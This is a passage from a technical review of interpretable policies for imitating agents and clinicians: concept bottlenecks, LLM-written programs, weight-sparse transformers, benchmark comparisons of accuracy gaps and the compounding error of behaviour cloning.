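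The tree in that study also takes its inputs from a neural network, which compresses each screen into 16 numbers. A person can follow a test such as "is feature 7 above 0.4?" without knowing what feature 7 measures. In a separate task, Qian and colleagues showed people clips of the original agent and its copy, and asked how much they trusted each one's decisions. Those ratings depend on how sensible the play looks, which is different from how readable the policy is.

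A builder can avoid most of these problems with a fairly small test. The participants should be similar to the people who will use the policy. One group predicts the policy's actions while looking at the exact version whose accuracy the builder intends to report, and another group predicts them without seeing the policy.

In an invented example, the policy orders a scan in 70% of the test cases, so someone who always answers "scan" would predict its action correctly 70% of the time. Doctors who haven't seen the policy get 78% right using their medical knowledge, and doctors who have read it get 90%. Reading the policy therefore adds 12 percentage points, a much smaller effect than the 90% alone suggests. If ten doctors in each group answer 20 questions each, each group gives 200 answers, but answers from the same doctor tend to be similar, so the result is less certain than it would be with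 200 independent answers.

The most useful test cases are those where the policy does something a doctor wouldn't expect. Doctors who rely on their own judgement will get these wrong, so a correct answer suggests that they read the policy. Questions about the policy as a whole, such as "which patients would it never scan?" or "what would have to change for this patient to get a scan?", need to be asked separately, because people may do well on single cases and badly on these, particularly when the tree is large.

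Repeating the test with trees of 8, 16, 32 and 64 leaves gives a second curve of how well people can predict the policy at each size. If accuracy levels off at 32 leaves but readers start making mistakes at 16, the builder has to give up either some accuracy or some understanding, and the two curves show roughly how much.

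## Images, long inputs and policies written as code

A decision tree is readable only if its inputs mean something to the reader. A doctor understands the test "is temperature above 38?", but a video-game agent usually receives pixels. The Atari agents in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) received four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. A reader learns almost nothing from a test of whether one pixel is bright, because the same pixel may show a ghost at one moment and an empty corridor the next.

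Pixel tests also predict poorly. If everything on the screen moves one pixel to the right, the situation is nearly the same, but many test results change. For example, a single tree did badly on Breiman's handwritten digits. Text has the same problem, because a rule about the 57th word fails when someone adds a word at the beginning.

Compressing the image first makes the tree smaller, but its tests then use unnamed features, like those in *ReShap*. One path in one of Qian and Zhao's Ms. Pac-Man trees reads:

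```
feature 12 <= 14173.283
feature 4  <= 2304.729
feature 2  <= 6694.608
-> action 7
```

Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by giving the policy named inputs, by having a language model write it as a program, and by removing most of the connections in the network.

### Objects and concepts between the screen and the policy

In Pong, a useful input is the height of the ball minus the height of the paddle. If the difference is above 3, the paddle should move up. A decision tree given this difference needs one test for the rule, whereas a tree given pixels would need branches for many combinations of ball and paddle positions.

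Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents around inputs like this. According to the *Scobots Poster*, an object detector first turns the screen into a list of objects and their properties. Another layer then calculates relations such as speed and distance, which an expert or a language model can propose. A neural policy learns to act on these relations, and the researchers extract a decision tree from it.

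People can also remove a relation they distrust. For example, if the opponent's paddle always stays level with the ball during training, the agent might learn to follow the paddle instead of the ball. Removing the opponent's position from the inputs would prevent this.

In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025) distilled black-box agents into linear models for Car Racing, Pong, Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. They report that these models perform well, use the same features as the original agents and capture their behaviour in critical states. The last result matters most, for the same reason that VIPER gives more weight to serious mistakes.

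Adding concepts seems to reduce reward very little. *LICORICE* reports no loss of performance with 500 or fewer human labels in three environments, and 5,000 or fewer in two harder ones. *Prism* (2026) tested agents that play Go and found that a concept layer made no measurable difference to one type of agent. Another type appeared to improve, probably only because the version without the layer still made occasional random moves during testing.

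However, some of the loss can move into the part that recognises the concepts, usually a neural network that nobody can read. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these networks were at least 95% accurate for each concept in Pong, Boxing and a simple grid world. If a policy uses ten concepts, each is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right on about 60% of screens (0.95^10). Many of these errors won't change the action, but a reader who checks only the rule will miss the ones that do.

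In a simulator, a builder can measure this loss by running the same policy with the true concepts and then with the predicted ones. The difference is due to recognition errors. If the policy still trails the black box with the true concepts, the list of concepts is incomplete or the rule is too simple, and better recognition wouldn't close that gap. Kohler and colleagues' distilled policies failed on Seaquest even with a list of objects as input.

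A concept can also carry more information than its name suggests. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* keeps each concept as a raw score instead of rounding it to yes or no, to preserve information. Suppose the scores for "ghost nearby" are 0.2 on one screen and 4.0 on another. Both round to yes, but the policy can treat them differently, perhaps because the score also reflects how far away the ghost is. A reader who sees only "yes" can't tell why the actions differ. The policies that use these concepts are neural networks, so only their inputs have clear meanings. The network for balancing a pole has two layers of 64 units, and the one for Boxing has two layers with at least 128 units in the first.

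The concepts in *Prism* have numbers instead of names. *Prism* tested their importance by replacing the agent's moves with random legal ones whenever a concept was active. Concept 16 was active in 15.4% of positions, and replacing the moves in those positions cut the win rate against the program GNU Go from 100% to 51.8%. Concept 47 was active in 33.0% of positions, but the same test lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. These results show which concepts the agent depends on, but someone still has to work out what concept 16 means.

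### Programs that predict the next action

A program can use loops, memory and named objects, so it can express routines that would need an enormous decision tree. But programs are hard to search for, because most small changes to code break it or have no useful effect. Only eight of the 88 works on readable policies in Saulières's survey, which stops at 2024, represent the policy as a program. Language models have made the search much easier because they can propose sensible code.

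Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, introduced ROTE, which predicts what an agent will do next after watching it briefly:

1. Give a language model the agent's recent observations and actions, if necessary after turning them into a description in plain English.
2. Ask it for many short Python programs that could explain them.
3. Run each program on the recorded observations and compare its actions with the real ones.
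4. Give more weight to programs that match, and optionally replace the unlikely ones with new proposals.
5. Predict the next action from the weighted programs.

The weights follow Bayes' rule:

weight of program λ ∝ prior weight of λ × Π P(*a*_*i* | *o*_*i*, λ)

Here *o*_*i* is an observation, *a*_*i* is the action that followed, and Π means multiplying the probabilities. Each program names a single action, which gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. This allows for occasional departures from the routine.

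Suppose there are six actions and ε is 0.1, so a correct prediction counts as 0.9 and a wrong one as 0.02. If one program matches nine of ten actions and another matches seven, the first program's weight is (0.9 / 0.02)² = 2,025 times the second's. One program therefore often has most of the weight, which makes the policy easier to read. Jha and colleagues found no meaningful difference in accuracy between keeping the best program and keeping the best 10 or 30.

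ROTE was tested in a grid world where agents move coloured blocks, and in a household simulator where a language model controls a robot assistant. The table shows the percentage of actions each method predicted correctly, using that method's best version and the best of three small language models. In the grid world, the methods had to predict several steps ahead.

| Whose actions | Random guessing | Language model predicts directly | Method that infers goals and beliefs | ROTE |
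|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in the grid world | 17% | 34% | 20% | 52% |
| People in the grid world | 17% | 18% | 16% | 33% |
| Robot assistant's next tool | 5% | 33% | 5% | 54% |

ROTE also did significantly better than behaviour cloning with a neural network in all three cases. But ROTE had two advantages in the grid world. The scripted agents were themselves programs, and the cloned network received images, so it had to learn to recognise blocks and walls as well as predict actions. The result shows that a language model's prior knowledge helps when there are few observations, but a network with the same inputs and plenty of data might do as well as a program or better.

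Jha and colleagues describe ROTE's accuracy in predicting people as human-level. ROTE did better than human predictors on some repetitive routines, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down, but worse on tasks with a goal, such as taking all the pink blocks to a corner. Two thirds of its multi-step predictions about people were still wrong.

The description in step 1 can lose a lot of information. In the household simulator, the observations were already structured text listing objects and their relationships. When a language model first rewrote them as a plain description, ROTE's accuracy fell from 54% to 16%.

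### Matching a neural network, then simplifying

Cognitive scientists have used a similar search to explain how people and animals learn from rewards. Each program receives the latest choice and reward, updates a small memory and gives probabilities for the next choice. A language model edits existing programs, and an algorithm fits each new program's numerical settings, such as its learning rate, to the recorded choices. Programs that predict other sessions well are more likely to be edited further.

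In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) found programs that beat the best hand-made models for three species. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for rats, a simple neural network significantly outperformed both the hand-made and the discovered programs.

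A larger search closed most of this gap. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, ran 100,000 steps of search on each of five data sets from people, monkeys, rats and flies. They scored programs by normalised likelihood, the geometric average of the probabilities a program gave to subjects' choices. On average, the best programs scored within 0.05 percentage points of recurrent networks. They scored higher on three data sets and 0.9 points lower on the human one.

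But those programs were long and repetitive. Kasenberg and colleagues measured complexity by Halstead effort, which estimates how hard code is to understand from its operators (such as + and =) and operands (such as variable names):

effort = *N* log₂ η × (η₁ / 2) × (*N*₂ / η₂)

*N* is the total number of operators and operands, and η is the number of different ones. η₁ is the number of different operators, *N*₂ is the total number of operands, and η₂ is the number of different operands. For example, the standard learning rule has an effort of 84, not counting the brackets:

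`value = value + rate * (reward - value)`

The simpler rule `value = reward` has an effort of 2.4. The best-fitting programs averaged almost 13 times the effort of the hand-made models.

The researchers then ran a second search for simpler programs. Each had to keep a minimum share of the best program's advantage over the hand-made model.

| Program | Advantage it had to keep | Effort, compared with best-fitting program | Researchers' view of readability |
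|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting | All | 100% | Too long and complex to interpret easily |
| Lightly simplified | 90% | 30% | Often impossible to understand fully |
| Moderately simplified | 75% | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
| Heavily simplified | 50% | 10% | Easy to understand |

The best program's advantage was 5.8 points on the human data, 1.4 on one rat task and about 0.5 on the other three data sets. Giving up half of that advantage therefore loses about 2.9 points on the human data and 0.7 or less on the animal data. As with POETREE's soft and simplified trees, the programs that match neural networks are not the ones that are easy to read.

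Reading the simpler programs still led to a discovery. People in the human data set played a four-option game like the one Eckstein and colleagues studied. The programs seemed to use the standard learning rule for the chosen option, but further tests showed that setting its value to the latest reward (`value = reward`) worked as well. The values of the other options drifted towards the average recent reward. If people learn this way, an earlier high reward should make them more likely to switch, because it still raises the values of the other options after a newer reward has replaced it as the value of the chosen one. Kasenberg and colleagues then found this pattern in the data.

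However, good predictions don't guarantee a sensible explanation. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) added checks that reject programs with an invalid structure and remove redundant parameters. Without structural checks, the search tended to produce models that violated known constraints on behaviour.

### Networks sparse enough to trace

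A neural network policy can also be transparent if it has few enough connections for a person to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI with most weights set to zero. After every training step, the algorithm kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

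These models predict the next piece of text in Python code. This is action matching only in a broad sense, with programmers as the demonstrators and each piece of text as an action. It doesn't test how well a sparse network would copy a doctor or a game-playing agent.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

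The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later part of the network copies the type from that earlier mark.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far, so a high average suggests a list inside another list. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cut-off is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 pieces of text has an average of 0.2, and the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. If the list grows to 40 pieces, the average falls to 0.05 and the model wrongly predicts one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of error from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model, which is much stronger evidence of understanding than a small circuit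 alone. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability.

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed total size made the circuits smaller but the text predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect this method to produce a leading model. Even on these simple tasks, a researcher needed about a day to understand each of the three circuits they studied closely.

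They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with simple translations between the two networks' internal values. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became more likely to output the other mark. These preliminary results suggest that a sparse model could help explain an existing network.

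*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked at single weights instead of circuits. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models had an understandable role, a far larger share than in ordinary models. But the same weight can do different things in different circuits, and understanding many weights separately may not be enough to understand how the whole model behaves.

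### Readable rules for language-model agents

Researchers have begun to fit readable programs to the choices of language models. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) studied how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors against simple computer opponents. They had 129,087 choices from 411 people and collected 90,000 from each of four language models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B.

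The programs predicted the choices of people and GPT OSS 120B about as well as a recurrent network did, and predicted the other three models' choices better. Wang and colleagues think the networks overfitted. To explain the choices, they used the simplest program that scored within 0.005 of the best.

These simpler programs suggested why the stronger models won more often than people. The program for people keeps three numbers, one for how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models keep nine, which record how often each move follows each of the three moves. The program for GPT 5.1 keeps 27. If an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, it plays all three equally often, so the three-number program can't predict its next move, but the nine-number programs can.

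Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses and don't claim that the language models calculate these numbers internally. The researchers also worked at Google, which makes the Gemini models. Still, an accuracy gap of roughly zero on held-out games is good evidence that short programs can describe a language model's choices in a simple game.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to explain individual errors on ARC puzzles, where the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They gave a language model a correct program and a wrong answer, and it proposed small edits to the program that might produce that answer. They kept every edited program that reproduced the wrong answer exactly. These programs explained about half of the errors made by people and by open-weight reasoning models.

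The language model already had the wrong answer when it wrote the program, so that figure isn't a prediction rate. Each human error that the programs could explain typically had two programs that fit it, so the answer alone often didn't show which rule the person had used. Only 23% of those errors had a program that also reproduced at least one of the examples the person had seen. Some of the other programs may reach the person's wrong answer through a different rule from the one the person used.

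The choices in these studies were also much simpler than those of an agent that writes software or browses the web. Rock-paper-scissors has three moves. The household robot had 19 tools, and ROTE predicted its next choice only 54% of the time. A software agent can write any command, and its decision may depend on thousands of lines of code and earlier output. None of these methods has produced a readable policy that matches such an agent's actions.

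## Measuring the loss against a black box

Researchers who design a readable policy tend to tune it carefully, then measure the accuracy gap against a recurrent network trained on standard settings. If that network is weak, the readable policy appears to involve no loss of accuracy.

A fair comparison treats every model alike:

1. Choose the patients and variables once, and give every model the same history. If a tree needs hand-made summaries of the past, give those summaries to a black box too.
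2. Divide the patients into training, validation and test groups, and use the same division for every model.
3. Train several kinds of black box and keep whichever does best on the validation patients.
4. Give each model the same number of tuning trials.
5. Score a trivial rule, such as repeating the last action, and a plain logistic regression.
6. Score the version of the readable policy that people will actually read.
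7. Calculate the gap separately on each division of the data, and report an interval for the difference.
8. Repeat the comparison on the cases that matter most, chosen in advance.

Few papers do all of this, and the omissions can change the conclusion.

### One benchmark in four papers

Four papers have tested models on the same task, predicting whether a doctor in the Alzheimer's study orders a brain scan. The table shows the models' AUROCs, rounded to two decimal places.

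| Model | Hüyük and colleagues, 2021 | Pace and colleagues, 2022 | Deuschel and colleagues, 2024 | Matsson and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| INTERPOLE | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 and 0.44 (copied) | not tested |
| POETREE, soft version | not tested | 0.62 | 0.62 (copied) | 0.63 |
| CPR | not tested | not tested | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | not reported | not reported | 0.66 | 0.57 to 0.66 |

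POETREE's score hardly changes, so its apparent loss depends mainly on which black box it is compared with. It beats the 2022 recurrent network by 0.03 and trails the two 2024 networks by 0.10 and 0.05. Only the 0.03 and 0.05 differences come from models that the same researchers ran on the same data. The 0.05 difference is probably the better estimate because the black box was stronger, although POETREE had only five tuning trials in that comparison.

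INTERPOLE scored 0.01 below a recurrent network in the paper that introduced it and 0.15 below one in a rival paper by Pace and colleagues. Its 0.44 in the second paper is worse than guessing, but only by one and a half standard errors, so it may have learned nothing useful. Pace and colleagues attribute the result to the model's restrictive assumptions. Those assumptions were the same when it scored 0.60, so they can't explain the whole difference.

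Logistic regression scored 0.66 in Deuschel and colleagues' paper, above every copied score for INTERPOLE and POETREE, which makes both models look less impressive. But their data may have been easier to predict. When Matsson and colleagues gave logistic regression the current observations and the previous action, it scored only 0.57, and it needed totals from the patient's history to reach 0.66. Logistic regression has almost nothing to tune, so the difference of 0.09 suggests that the two groups prepared their data differently. Running such a simple model is a quick way to check whether scores from two papers are comparable.

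### What changed between the papers

The number of patients hardly varied, but the inputs and the tuning did.

| Paper | Patients | What the models could use | Tuning of the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hüyük and colleagues | 1,626 after filtering | Dementia ratings, scan decisions and scan results from earlier visits | Fixed settings |
| Pace and colleagues | 1,626 after filtering | The current rating as well, with the last scan's result | Fixed settings |
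| Deuschel and colleagues | 1,605 | The same, with the previous decision as a separate input to the network | Best of three network sizes |
| Matsson and colleagues | 1,605 | The same, plus age, sex, education, marital status and a gene linked to Alzheimer's | Best of five random combinations of settings |

In the 2021 setup, the model predicts the scan decision without that visit's dementia rating, so at a first visit it has no information about the patient. The later papers supply the current rating, so the 0.60 and the 0.44 for INTERPOLE come from two slightly different tasks.

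Pace and colleagues also tuned the models unevenly in 2022. They searched over four of POETREE's settings, including the length of the history vector, which they varied from 1 to 20. They describe the recurrent network as having one layer of 64 memory units and one ordinary layer of 64, with a fixed learning rate. The 2021 paper describes the same network. It might have done better with a different size or learning rate, particularly with so few patients.

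Even in their 2024 comparison, Matsson and colleagues didn't tune every model the same way, because they ran CPR with its designers' code and tuning ranges. CPR's 0.7-point lead over the recurrent network is too small to mean much under those conditions.

The recurrent network's 0.72 may be too high for a different reason. To estimate uncertainty, Deuschel and colleagues drew ten random samples from the data with replacement, which selects some patients more than once, then divided each sample into training, validation and test groups. Unless they kept each patient's copies together, the same patient could appear in both the training and test data.

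On average, each test patient has one other copy in the sample, and each copy has a 70% chance of being in the training group. The probability that no copy is in the training group is about e^(−0.7) = 0.5, so roughly half of the test patients would also be training patients. A flexible model could then score well partly by memorizing them.

Adding age and sex raised CPR's score from 0.72 to 0.76, which fits this explanation because a patient's age would make a copy easier to recognise. In the other 2024 paper, CPR had age, sex and several more variables but scored only 0.69. Still, copied patients can't explain why logistic regression did so well, since it has too few weights to memorise individual patients. The cause could also be some other difference in how the groups prepared the data.

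### A larger disagreement over antibiotics

The scores for predicting antibiotic prescriptions in intensive care differ even more.

| Model | Pace and colleagues | Deuschel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Recurrent network with long short-term memory | not reported separately | 0.84 |
| POETREE | 0.68 | 0.68 (copied) |
| INTERPOLE | 0.65 | 0.65 (copied) |
| CPR | not tested | 0.82 |
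| Tree or logistic regression without history | 0.50 (tree) | 0.57 (regression) |

POETREE scores 0.01 above the recurrent network in its own paper but 0.15 below the one in the later paper. Deuschel and colleagues report that CPR improves on the previous best readable method by 22%, but that figure depends on a copied score for POETREE, and nobody ran the two models on the same antibiotics data. CPR trails the recurrent networks by 0.01 to 0.02, which is a much more informative comparison because all of those models used the same data.

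The change in variables explains very little of the jump from 0.67 to 0.83. Deuschel and colleagues dropped haemoglobin, which was almost interchangeable with another blood measurement. When they restored it and used all eight original variables, the recurrent network still scored 0.81. The number of patients was also nearly the same, at 4,195 compared with 4,222.

The previous prescription may matter more. The recurrent network in the later paper receives it directly. POETREE, as Pace and colleagues describe it, receives the current measurements and a history vector that the tree itself produced, so its inputs don't show whether the doctor prescribed antibiotics the day before. This is less of a problem in the Alzheimer's task, because "no scan" is one of the possible scan results. However, Pace and colleagues' general description of recurrent networks includes past actions, so a missing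 prescription may not explain why their own network scored only 0.67.

Yesterday's prescription clearly helps predict today's. Deuschel and colleagues sorted 2,938 patients by their treatment over four days. Doctors gave antibiotics throughout to 1,707 of them and never to 384, so treatment stayed the same for 71%. A rule that repeats yesterday's decision would be right for these patients on every day after the first. Neither paper gives that rule's score, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.83 comes from anything other than yesterday's prescription.

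The Brier scores on Alzheimer's scans also lack a trivial baseline. A model that ranks cases at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the frequency of the action. In Pace and colleagues' results, models that ranked about as well as chance had AUPRCs between 0.72 and 0.82, which suggests that doctors ordered scans at around three quarters of visits. Always predicting a probability of 0.75 would then give a Brier score of about 0.19. POETREE and the recurrent network both scored 0.18, so their predictions may have been barely better than that constant.

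### Putting an interval on the gap

Hüyük and colleagues conclude that INTERPOLE loses little or no accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.60 ± 0.04, against 0.61 ± 0.05 for the recurrent network. If these are standard errors and the two scores vary independently, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 0.14 to a gain of about 0.12. That is consistent with no loss, but also with a loss large enough to make the model useless. The results on their simulated task are similarly imprecise, with INTERPOLE's error in predicting when a doctor would stop testing at 5.38 ± 1.14, compared with 5.91 ± 1.29 for the network.

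POETREE's lead in 2022 is uncertain too. The scores of 0.62 ± 0.01 and 0.59 ± 0.04 give an interval for the difference that runs from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.11. The test group was a tenth of the patients, about 160 people, too few to measure a small gap precisely.

These intervals are wider than necessary because they are calculated as if the two scores were unrelated. If both models are tested on the same patients, a group that is hard to predict lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels much of that variation. The following figures are invented.

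| Division of the data | Black box | Readable policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

The average gap is 0.02, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.03 when calculated from the individual gaps, so the loss is small but probably real. An analyst who compared the two columns of scores without pairing them would get a wider interval, from about −0.03 to 0.07, and might report no detectable loss.

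The five training groups share many patients, so this method's results aren't fully independent and its interval is somewhat too narrow. Another method is to train the models once, then draw patients from the test group with replacement and recalculate both scores a thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences between the scores forms the interval. The analyst should draw whole patients instead of single visits, because one patient's visits tend to be alike. Drawing after the data are divided also avoids the problem of copied patients.

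Wide intervals can also be a sign of unstable training. In the sepsis results from Matsson and colleagues, the recurrent tree's average AUROC of 77.0% has an interval from 69.5% to 85.5%, while the recurrent network's runs from 95.7% to 95.8%. The tree's wide interval suggests that training sometimes went badly, because a model that couldn't express the doctors' rule would probably fall short by a similar amount each time.

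### Other measures and smaller groups

A policy that scores worse than another on one measure can score better on a different one. Matsson and colleagues also report calibration error, the average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The tree in this table used the current observations, the previous action and totals from the patient's history.

| Task | Tree's calibration error | Recurrent network's calibration error |
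|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's scans | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Arthritis | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Sepsis | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Lung disease | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The tree was better calibrated on all four tasks, although its AUROC was lower on three. Its probabilities weren't necessarily better overall, because a policy that gives everyone the average probability can be perfectly calibrated. Logistic regression with only the current observations had a calibration error of 1.9% on Alzheimer's scans, even though it could barely tell the cases apart. The logarithmic loss or the Brier score is a safer choice when the probabilities matter.

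The analyst should choose the groups to score separately, such as visits where the treatment changed, before seeing any results. Otherwise they can easily find a group in which the preferred model happens to do well.

Accuracy estimates for small groups can be very imprecise. Deuschel and colleagues report a drastic improvement from CPR for patients under 20, but the test data for that group contained only nine observations. If a policy predicted seven of nine decisions correctly, the 95% interval for its true accuracy would run from 40% to 97%. With 400 independent decisions and an accuracy of 80%, the margin would be about 4 percentage points either way. For a rare group, it may be better to list the individual cases and have a doctor review them.

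### The share of the achievable gain

A 3-point gap between a transparent policy and a black box is hard to interpret without knowing how well a trivial rule scores. If the trivial rule scores 50 and the best black box scores 95, a policy that scores 92 has learned most of what can be predicted. If the trivial rule scores 91, the same policy has learned very little beyond it.

One way to take this into account is to calculate

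share of achievable gain = (readable − trivial) / (black box − trivial)

A share of 0% means the readable policy is no better than the trivial rule, and 100% means it matches the black box. The economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind, called completeness, of how much of the predictable variation in behaviour an economic theory captures. They compare prediction errors, but the same calculation works with AUROC.

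The next table applies it to the results from Matsson and colleagues. The trivial rule is a tree that uses only the previous action. Scores are AUROCs as percentages.

| Task | Previous action | Best tree | Prototype model | Recurrent network | Tree's share | Prototype model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's scans | 53.8 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 82% | 91% |
| Arthritis | 94.7 | 96.5 | 96.2 | 96.8 | 86% | 71% |
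| Sepsis | 90.6 | 92.6 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 39% | 84% |
| Lung disease | 95.0 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 120% | 80% |

For sepsis, the calculation for the tree is (92.6 − 90.6) / (95.7 − 90.6) = 2.0 / 5.1 = 39%. For arthritis it is (96.5 − 94.7) / (96.8 − 94.7) = 1.8 / 2.1 = 86%.

The tree trails the recurrent network by similar amounts on the two tasks, 2.6 points on Alzheimer's scans and 3.1 on sepsis, but it achieves most of the possible gain on Alzheimer's scans and well under half on sepsis. The prototype model achieves 84% of the possible gain on sepsis, so readability in general does not explain the tree's low share. But the prototype model relies on a black-box encoder, so some of its extra accuracy comes with a loss of transparency.

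The 120% for lung disease isn't strong evidence that the tree is better than the network, because the intervals for their scores overlap (96.4 to 97.0 for the tree, 96.3 to 96.6 for the network). When the black box beats the trivial rule by only 1.5 points, an error of 0.3 points in the tree's score changes the share by 20 percentage points. The share therefore needs its own interval, and the original scores should always appear beside it.

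The result also depends on the trivial rule. These are the tree's shares in sepsis with four different baselines:

| Trivial baseline | Baseline AUROC | Tree's share |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 93% |
| Logistic regression on the previous action | 88.0 | 60% |
| Tree on the previous action | 90.6 | 39% |
| Neural network on the previous action | 91.1 | 33% |

Almost any policy looks good against a baseline of guessing when doctors usually repeat their previous action. The other three baselines use the same information and differ only in how well they use it. The tree is a sensible baseline for comparing readable policies because it is readable itself and does nearly as well as the neural network. The analyst should choose the baseline before looking at the shares.

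The previous action is probably too weak a baseline for Alzheimer's scans, since many procedures follow the study's timetable. A rule based only on the visit number might predict many of the scans, but none of the four papers reports results for such a rule. If it scored 60, the tree's share would fall from 82% to 68%.

### When the black box improves

The share of achievable gain can't correct for a weak black box. With guessing as the baseline, POETREE's share on Alzheimer's scans is 133% against the recurrent network of Pace and colleagues, 71% against that of Matsson and colleagues, and 55% against that of Deuschel and colleagues. The 55% figure uses POETREE's copied score.

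The accuracy of the best black box is only an estimate of how well anyone could predict the decisions. All four papers rely on neural networks, and none tests boosted trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Boosted trees are often hard to beat on tables of clinical measurements. Recurrent networks aren't always the best neural networks either, since an ordinary network with hand-made history features scored 96.9 on the arthritis data, slightly above the recurrent network's 96.8.

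Newer methods can raise the standard further. In a May 2026 study of children on heart-lung support, a pretrained tabular model did better than both boosted trees and a neural network. This kind of model is trained on many other tables first, which can help when the new data covers few patients. The study didn't test a readable policy, so it doesn't estimate an accuracy gap, but it suggests that a gap measured against boosted trees or an ordinary neural network may be too small.

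Suppose a trivial rule scores 0.70, a readable policy 0.80 and a recurrent network 0.82. The gap between the readable policy and the network is 0.02, and the readable policy's share of the network's improvement over the trivial rule is 83%. If a pretrained model then reaches 0.85 on the same patients, the gap grows to 0.05 and the share falls to 67%, although the readable policy hasn't changed.

Adding variables can have a similar effect. Matsson and colleagues suggest that the low scores on Alzheimer's scans, between 0.6 and 0.7, may reflect differences between institutions and between doctors. If so, recording the hospital could help every model, and the gap might grow or shrink depending on which models it helps most.

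Anyone who reports an accuracy gap between a transparent policy and a black box should name the black box, its inputs and the amount of tuning it received. It also helps to keep each model's predictions for every test case, where privacy rules allow. Another researcher can then run a stronger black box on the same cases and calculate the new gap without copying a score from a different dataset.

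## What a lower match costs in use

Suppose a readable policy matches 95% of a demonstrator's actions and the best black box matches 97%. That gap could be harmless or ruinous, depending on whether the policy is used to act in the demonstrator's place, to explain how the demonstrator decides, or to help estimate from old records how some other policy would have done.

### Small errors over a long run

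Patients in the lung-disease data had a median of 18 decisions. If errors were independent, a policy with 95% agreement would match all 18 for 40% of patients (0.95^18), and a policy with 97% agreement would do so for 58%.

Real errors are rarely independent. If all the errors fell on the same few patients, the policy with 95% agreement would match every decision for 95% of patients, but if no patient had more than one error, it would do so for only 10%. A builder can count the runs in which every decision matches and report that figure too.

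These percentages apply only to old records, because a policy that acts for itself also affects which situations it meets next. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out the standard worst-case limit for behaviour cloning. A simple version has *H* steps, each worth up to 1 point, and a probability ε of disagreeing with the demonstrator at each step. In the worst case, the first mistake loses the point for that step and for every later one. A mistake at the first step then costs *H* points, one at the second step costs *H* − 1, and so on:

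expected loss ≤ ε × (*H* + (*H* − 1) + … + 1) = ε × *H*(*H* + 1)/2

| Over 18 steps | 95% agreement | 97% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Complete runs matched, if errors are independent | 40% | 58% |
| Points lost, if a mistake costs only its own step | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Limit on points lost, if a mistake forfeits the rest of the run | 8.6 | 5.1 |

The limit on how much reward the agent can lose grows with the square of the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calls this error compounding. At 95% agreement, the limit reaches the entire reward at about 40 steps, so it guarantees nothing for longer runs.

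Mistakes do less damage when the policy can recover from them. If a car that drifts a little can steer back, DAgger's upper bound on the total loss grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. The bound is no better than behavioral cloning's if one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff.

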